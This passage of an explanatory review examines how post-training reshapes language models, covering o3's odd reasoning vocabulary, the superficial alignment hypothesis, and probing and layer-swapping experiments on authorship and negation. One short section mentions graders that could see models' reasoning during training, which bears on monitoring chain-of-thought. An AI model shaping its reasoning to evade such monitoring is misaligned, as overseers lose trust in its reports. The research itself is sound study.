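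Pretraining is a weaker explanation for o3's vocabulary, since people don't write "disclaim disclaim". Some commenters attribute it to drift, in which a model's language slowly changes because the reward doesn't constrain it. DeepSeek's experiment with the 7B model is the best evidence for drift, because the model's language became less consistent even though it had started from readable examples. The experiment doesn't rule out that language mixing was useful, since preventing it slightly lowered coding scores.

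Drift and pretraining are compatible explanations. Pretraining supplies the words and habits, and reinforcement learning can make some of them more common if they occur in successful attempts. In the goblin case a reward favoured particular words directly, but a reward for correct answers can also favour certain words by accident.

A commenter who had studied o3's transcripts reported that the extreme repetition mostly appeared during later safety training, which used SFT on the reasoning itself. Before that stage, the model already used words with new meanings, but it did not repeat them in this way. So the most famous examples may not come from rewarding correct results.

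### Newer models

Results for newer models are mixed. The evaluation group METR found limited evidence that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, used less non-standard language in its reasoning than GPT-5. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* reported a test of the model of the same name by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems. Non-Latin script made up 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens, about 34 times GPT-5's 0.016%. The foreign words often made sense in their English sentences and were more frequent when the model was stuck in a loop.

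In the same discussion, nostalgebraist reports that the reasoning of Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and several other model families is much closer to ordinary English than that of OpenAI's o3, although some of these models are more capable. This is one experienced user's impression, and hosting problems can distort such comparisons.

Clean reasoning in a new model also doesn't show that rewards for correct answers leave prose intact, because developers may have trained on the reasoning itself. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that the AI graders that set the rewards could see the reasoning during some training of recent models. Anthropic made the same mistake with Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

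## How deep the change goes: tests with few examples, prompts and exchanged layers

DeepSeek began making R1's reasoning readable with a fairly small set of examples. If so little training can change how a model writes, the base model may already have had the ability. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already write a coherent answer, and post-training only makes such answers likely.

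### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65B LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers and did no preference training. Most examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, while the answers all followed the style of a helpful assistant.

People then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with chatbots available in April 2023 on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time and at least as good as text-davinci-003's 65% of the time. LIMA did better than Alpaca 65B, which started from the same base model and was fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The results show how little training was enough, but they don't measure how much that training changed the model, because the comparison left out the untuned base model.

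LIMA's conversation tests give more evidence about coherence. None of the 1,000 training examples had more than one exchange, and in six of ten test conversations the model failed to follow the prompt within three turns. The researchers then retrained the base model with 30 conversations added to the examples. Failures fell from 15 of 42 answers to 1 of 46, and the share of excellent answers rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty conversations seem too few to have taught the model to follow a discussion from scratch.

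### Which tokens change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared a post-trained model with its base model token by token. The post-trained model answered a question with greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the post-trained model's next token. They called a token unshifted if the base model ranked it first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

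Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of Llama 2 7B Chat's tokens were unshifted, meaning the base model also ranked them first, and 92.2% were among the base model's top three. Two other pairs of 7B models had similarly few shifted tokens. The shifted tokens were mostly words that convey style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry". Most factual content was in unshifted tokens. For example, in an answer about the smallest dog breed, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" first once the reply had begun "Thank you for asking! The". The base and chat models differed most at the start of an answer, and the difference shrank as the answer went on.

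This fits the idea that a predictor can infer from a few opening words what sort of author it is imitating, as in the persona selection model. It doesn't show that the base model would have written the answer alone, because at every position it was continuing the post-trained model's text. If 8% of tokens are shifted, a 200-token answer has 16 places where the base model would probably have chosen a different token. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, compare this to chess, where a weak program may choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but the other 5% can still be very hard to find.

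Ranks also can't show a loss of variety. If training raises a token's probability from 50% to 88%, answers become much less varied, but this method counts the token as unshifted because it ranked first before and after training.

### A prompt in place of training

If the missing part is mostly style, a prompt might supply it. Lin and colleagues wrote one of 1,011 tokens, with a description of a helpful and careful assistant and three sample exchanges. The sample answers opened by engaging with the question, used numbered points where suitable and ended with a short summary. GPT models then scored answers to the 1,000 prompts from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. These are the averages:

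| Model | Base, simple template | Base, three examples | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |

The prompt closed about nine-tenths of the gap for the small Llama model and more than closed it for the large one. Clarity, which is the closest of the six measures to coherence, rose from 3.83 to 4.81 in the small model, compared with 4.83 for its chat version.

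The style of the examples seems to have mattered a lot. With plainly written examples and no description of an assistant, the small model averaged only 3.18. But Lin and colleagues had modelled their examples on the structure of ChatGPT's and GPT-4's answers, and GPT-4 did most of the scoring, so some answers may have scored higher partly because they resembled GPT-4's own. People agreed with the GPT judgments in 87.8% of comparisons, though they may also prefer answers in that style. The researchers also found their prompted models weak at code and mathematics, and thought these tasks might still need tuning.

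A later paper, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested the same prompt on MT-Bench, an established set of conversational questions. The prompt fell short of instruction tuning, especially with stronger base models, the reverse of Lin and colleagues' pattern. More and better-chosen examples narrowed the gap. The settings for picking tokens were also crucial, as they were for GPT-2.

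### Tuning on answers alone, and three rules

Ordinary instruction tuning shows a model which answer belongs to which prompt. Hewitt and colleagues instead fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and an early OLMo model on LIMA's answers with the prompts left blank. A judging model preferred these answer-only versions to versions tuned on the full examples about 43% of the time for both models, where 50% would mean equal quality. Against the same fully tuned versions, the untuned base models won only 2.4% and 4.7% of the time.

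The base models could evidently already match answers to prompts. When Hewitt and colleagues paired a prompt with its real answer and with the answer to another prompt, the Llama base model gave the real answer a higher probability 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the tuned version. Both answers can still be very improbable in a base model, which may predict another question instead. Training on answers makes answers in general more probable, and the model's existing ranking then favors the right one.

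Llama models tuned only on poems, recipes, short programs or school mathematics could still respond sensibly to other requests, with win rates of 15% to 24%. A model tuned on chess games instead answered almost everything with a list of moves.

Finally, the researchers left the weights alone and wrote three rules:

- Gradually raise the probability of ending the answer.
- Lower the probability of any token the answer has already used.
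- Change the probabilities of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. For example, make "I" and "We" less likely, because the base model often used them to begin a mistaken refusal.

The rules give each possible next token w a score, which they turn into probabilities and multiply by the base model's:

$$p(w\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\,p_{\text{rules}}(w\mid x).$$

A score of −2, for instance, makes a token about seven times less likely relative to one with a score of 0. With all three rules, Llama's win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4%. Dropping only the rule about endings cut it to 10.4%, and dropping only one of the other two cut it to 14% or 16%, depending on the rule.

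Two of the rules address repetition and failure to stop, both familiar faults of base models. Hewitt and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so the base model's low 2.4% win rate may partly reflect loops, and the rule against repetition may partly compensate for the decoding method rather than the model. The 24.4% win rate is also well below 50%, even though the opposing model was tuned on only about 1,000 examples.

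### Where more training keeps helping

Zhou and colleagues found that training a 7B model on up to 16 times as many examples did not make its answers more helpful, as judged by ChatGPT. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) instead used tests with definite answers, and found that reasoning improved significantly as the number of examples grew. Suitable post-training also helped models use new knowledge to answer questions that require several steps. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

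*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain by adjusting only its output layer, the last step, which turns internal activity into token probabilities. Adjusting this layer made a base model safer and less toxic, but the model still trailed the fully post-trained model on school mathematics and TruthfulQA.

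Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that much of this dispute comes from vague words such as "knowledge". They propose measuring how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{length}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}.$$

This is the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ on task T with access to the weights θ. The program may contain a compressed prompt, some training examples or a set of weight changes, all of which count towards its length. The hypothesis is then that, given a pretrained model, short programs are enough for many tasks that would otherwise be complex.

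With a minimal prompt, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on the GSM8K word problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly did better. Raghavendra and colleagues' results are compatible with these scores, because a short program may bring most of the gain while the last few points require far more information.

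Post-training mainly made good performance easier to reach. Olmo 3's 7B base model needed a program of about 600 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score, while for the post-trained version anything beyond about one kilobyte made little difference. These lengths are upper limits, because the shortest possible program can't be computed. Post-training also raised the best score the researchers could reach. Their best GSM8K score with another base model, SmolLM3, was 58.4%, and its post-trained version reached 82.8%. The developers had included GSM8K's training problems in post-training, which may explain part of the gain.

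A short program can still change a model's writing drastically. For example, the instruction "Mention goblins in every answer." takes 32 bytes. All the changes in style and variety described in earlier sections could therefore come from a small amount of added information.

Post-training can also make some existing abilities harder to use. In *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, Irsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) weakened the effect of instruction tuning, producing models between the base and Instruct versions. These models did better than the Instruct versions on classic language tasks with examples in the prompt, but followed instructions less well. Similarly, InstructGPT followed instructions better than its base model but scored lower on public tests.

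### Information that the answers don't use

All these experiments judge a model by what it writes. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) also examined models' internal activity, to find out whether post-training changes what a model represents about a text or how it turns that representation into an answer. In the main task, six base models with 4 to 12 billion weights and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper passages and 238 textbook summaries.

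A model processes a prompt in several dozen layers, and each layer computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, for every token. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in this state by a weight and adds up the results. Laubrock trained probes on texts with known authors and tested them on other texts. If a probe does well, the state contains information about authorship in an easily readable form.

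For the models' own answers, Laubrock compared the log-probabilities of "AI" and "human" as the next word. This gives each text a score, which is higher the more the model leans towards "AI". Suppose we pick one AI text and one human text at random. The probability that the AI text has the higher score is called the AUC, and the sensitivity is

$$d'=\sqrt{2}\;z(\text{AUC}),$$

where z converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. An AUC of 50% gives a d′ of 0, and 76% gives a d′ of 1. At 24%, d′ is −1, and the model leans the wrong way. A model that always answers "human" can still have a high d′ if it leans that way less strongly for AI texts, so d′ separates the ability to tell texts apart from a habit of giving one answer.

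The probes did well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper passages and 3.70 for the summaries. The models' own answers often had a d′ near or below 0. Post-training lowered the answers' d′ by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). A drop of that size from chance would lower the AUC from 50% to about 40%. The answers' d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons. With a reworded prompt, the average drop was 0.29, but many individual results changed, so the drop is a tendency across models that may not hold for each one.

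Classifiers that only counted words did as well as the probes or better, which makes the probes' success less impressive. Source classifiers can similarly recognise a model by its vocabulary. The models could therefore rely on cues that were plainly in the text, without a deep understanding of authorship.

Most post-trained models treated long words and many nouns as signs that a chat message came from an AI, although the AI messages had a smaller share of nouns than the students' own. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype. It would fit the noun-heavy prose that Reinhart and colleagues found in GPT-4o, but not the messages of recent models imitating a group chat.

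### Exchanging layers

A probe trained on a base model's states for the text itself worked almost as well on the post-trained version. At the last position in the prompt, where the answer forms, it worked much worse in the upper layers. Post-training apparently left the representation of the text mostly unchanged but reorganised the representation at that last position. In four of the six model families, newly trained probes also recovered less information there from at least one set of texts after post-training, so the information was still readable but sometimes less so.

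To locate the change, Laubrock combined two versions of a model by taking the lower layers from one and the upper layers from the other. This works because both versions have the same design and started from the same weights. The next table shows the results on the textbook summaries for Apertus 1.5 8B, an open model with 32 layers.

| Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–32 | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 |
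| After SFT | After SFT | −0.04 |
| Base | After SFT | 0.59 |
| After SFT | Base | −0.50 |

The first eight layers decided the result, rather than the upper layers, so SFT didn't change only the final stage. In OLMo 2, the change also depended on the early layers. However, two of the combinations in the table fall outside the range of the original models, so mixing layers has effects of its own. On the chats, using early layers from the base model undid much or all of the effect of SFT, but using the first eight layers from the SFT version wasn't enough to produce it.

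A finer test exchanged internal states at chosen positions in the prompt. Halfway up the network, replacing the states for the text had no effect in either model, while replacing the states for the question and answer cue that followed the text transferred the whole difference. Lower down, the states for the text also carried part of the difference in Apertus, but not in OLMo 2.

Laubrock therefore sees partial support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Post-training changes the model's representation of the text little and mostly affects how the model uses that representation when it processes the question. But the change begins in early layers and can make a judgment much better or worse, so post-training alters more than the output format. This may also help explain why adjusting only the output layer fell short in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

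### Statements with "not"

In a second task, post-training improved the answers. The models judged statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes on all six base models separated true from false statements perfectly, which gives the maximum d′ of 4.54 for this test. Some of the models' answers were far worse:

| Model | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained | Probe, post-trained |
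|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 | 4.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 | 4.31 |

The Apertus and OLMo 2 base models may have judged whether the city and country belonged together and ignored the "not". A probe trained on ordinary statements made this mistake when Laubrock applied it to the negated ones. (The Gemma base models rarely answered "True" or "False" at all, so their scores are less reliable.)

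This is stronger evidence of unused knowledge than the authorship task, because a model can't work out where Bokaro is by counting words. In Apertus and OLMo 2, exchanging layers traced most of the repair to layers 9 to 16. In OLMo 2, copying only the statement's layer-12 states from the SFT version into the base model transferred 82% of the improvement. Here SFT had changed how the model represented the statement itself, which fits the hypothesis less well.

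### Two thousand labelled texts

The SFT data may explain why training helped with one judgment and harmed the other. OLMo 2's SFT data contains 2,685 requests to judge whether something is true, but Laubrock found none that ask whether an AI wrote a text. To test whether such examples matter, Laubrock fine-tuned copies of the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations and, for some copies, added about 2,000 news texts correctly labeled "human" or "AI".

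Training copies on the labels as well as the conversations, rather than on the conversations alone, raised d′ from −0.06 to 2.18 on the newspaper passages and from −0.12 to 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.58 on the chats. The cues that identify AI-written news are misleading on chat messages, and a probe trained on news made the same error.

The probes for the texts themselves hardly changed, so a small amount of data had changed how the model used information it already represented. Training on the 20,000 conversations alone didn't reproduce the drop in sensitivity that followed OLMo 2's official SFT, which used about 940,000. It is still unknown which conversations in the larger set caused the drop.
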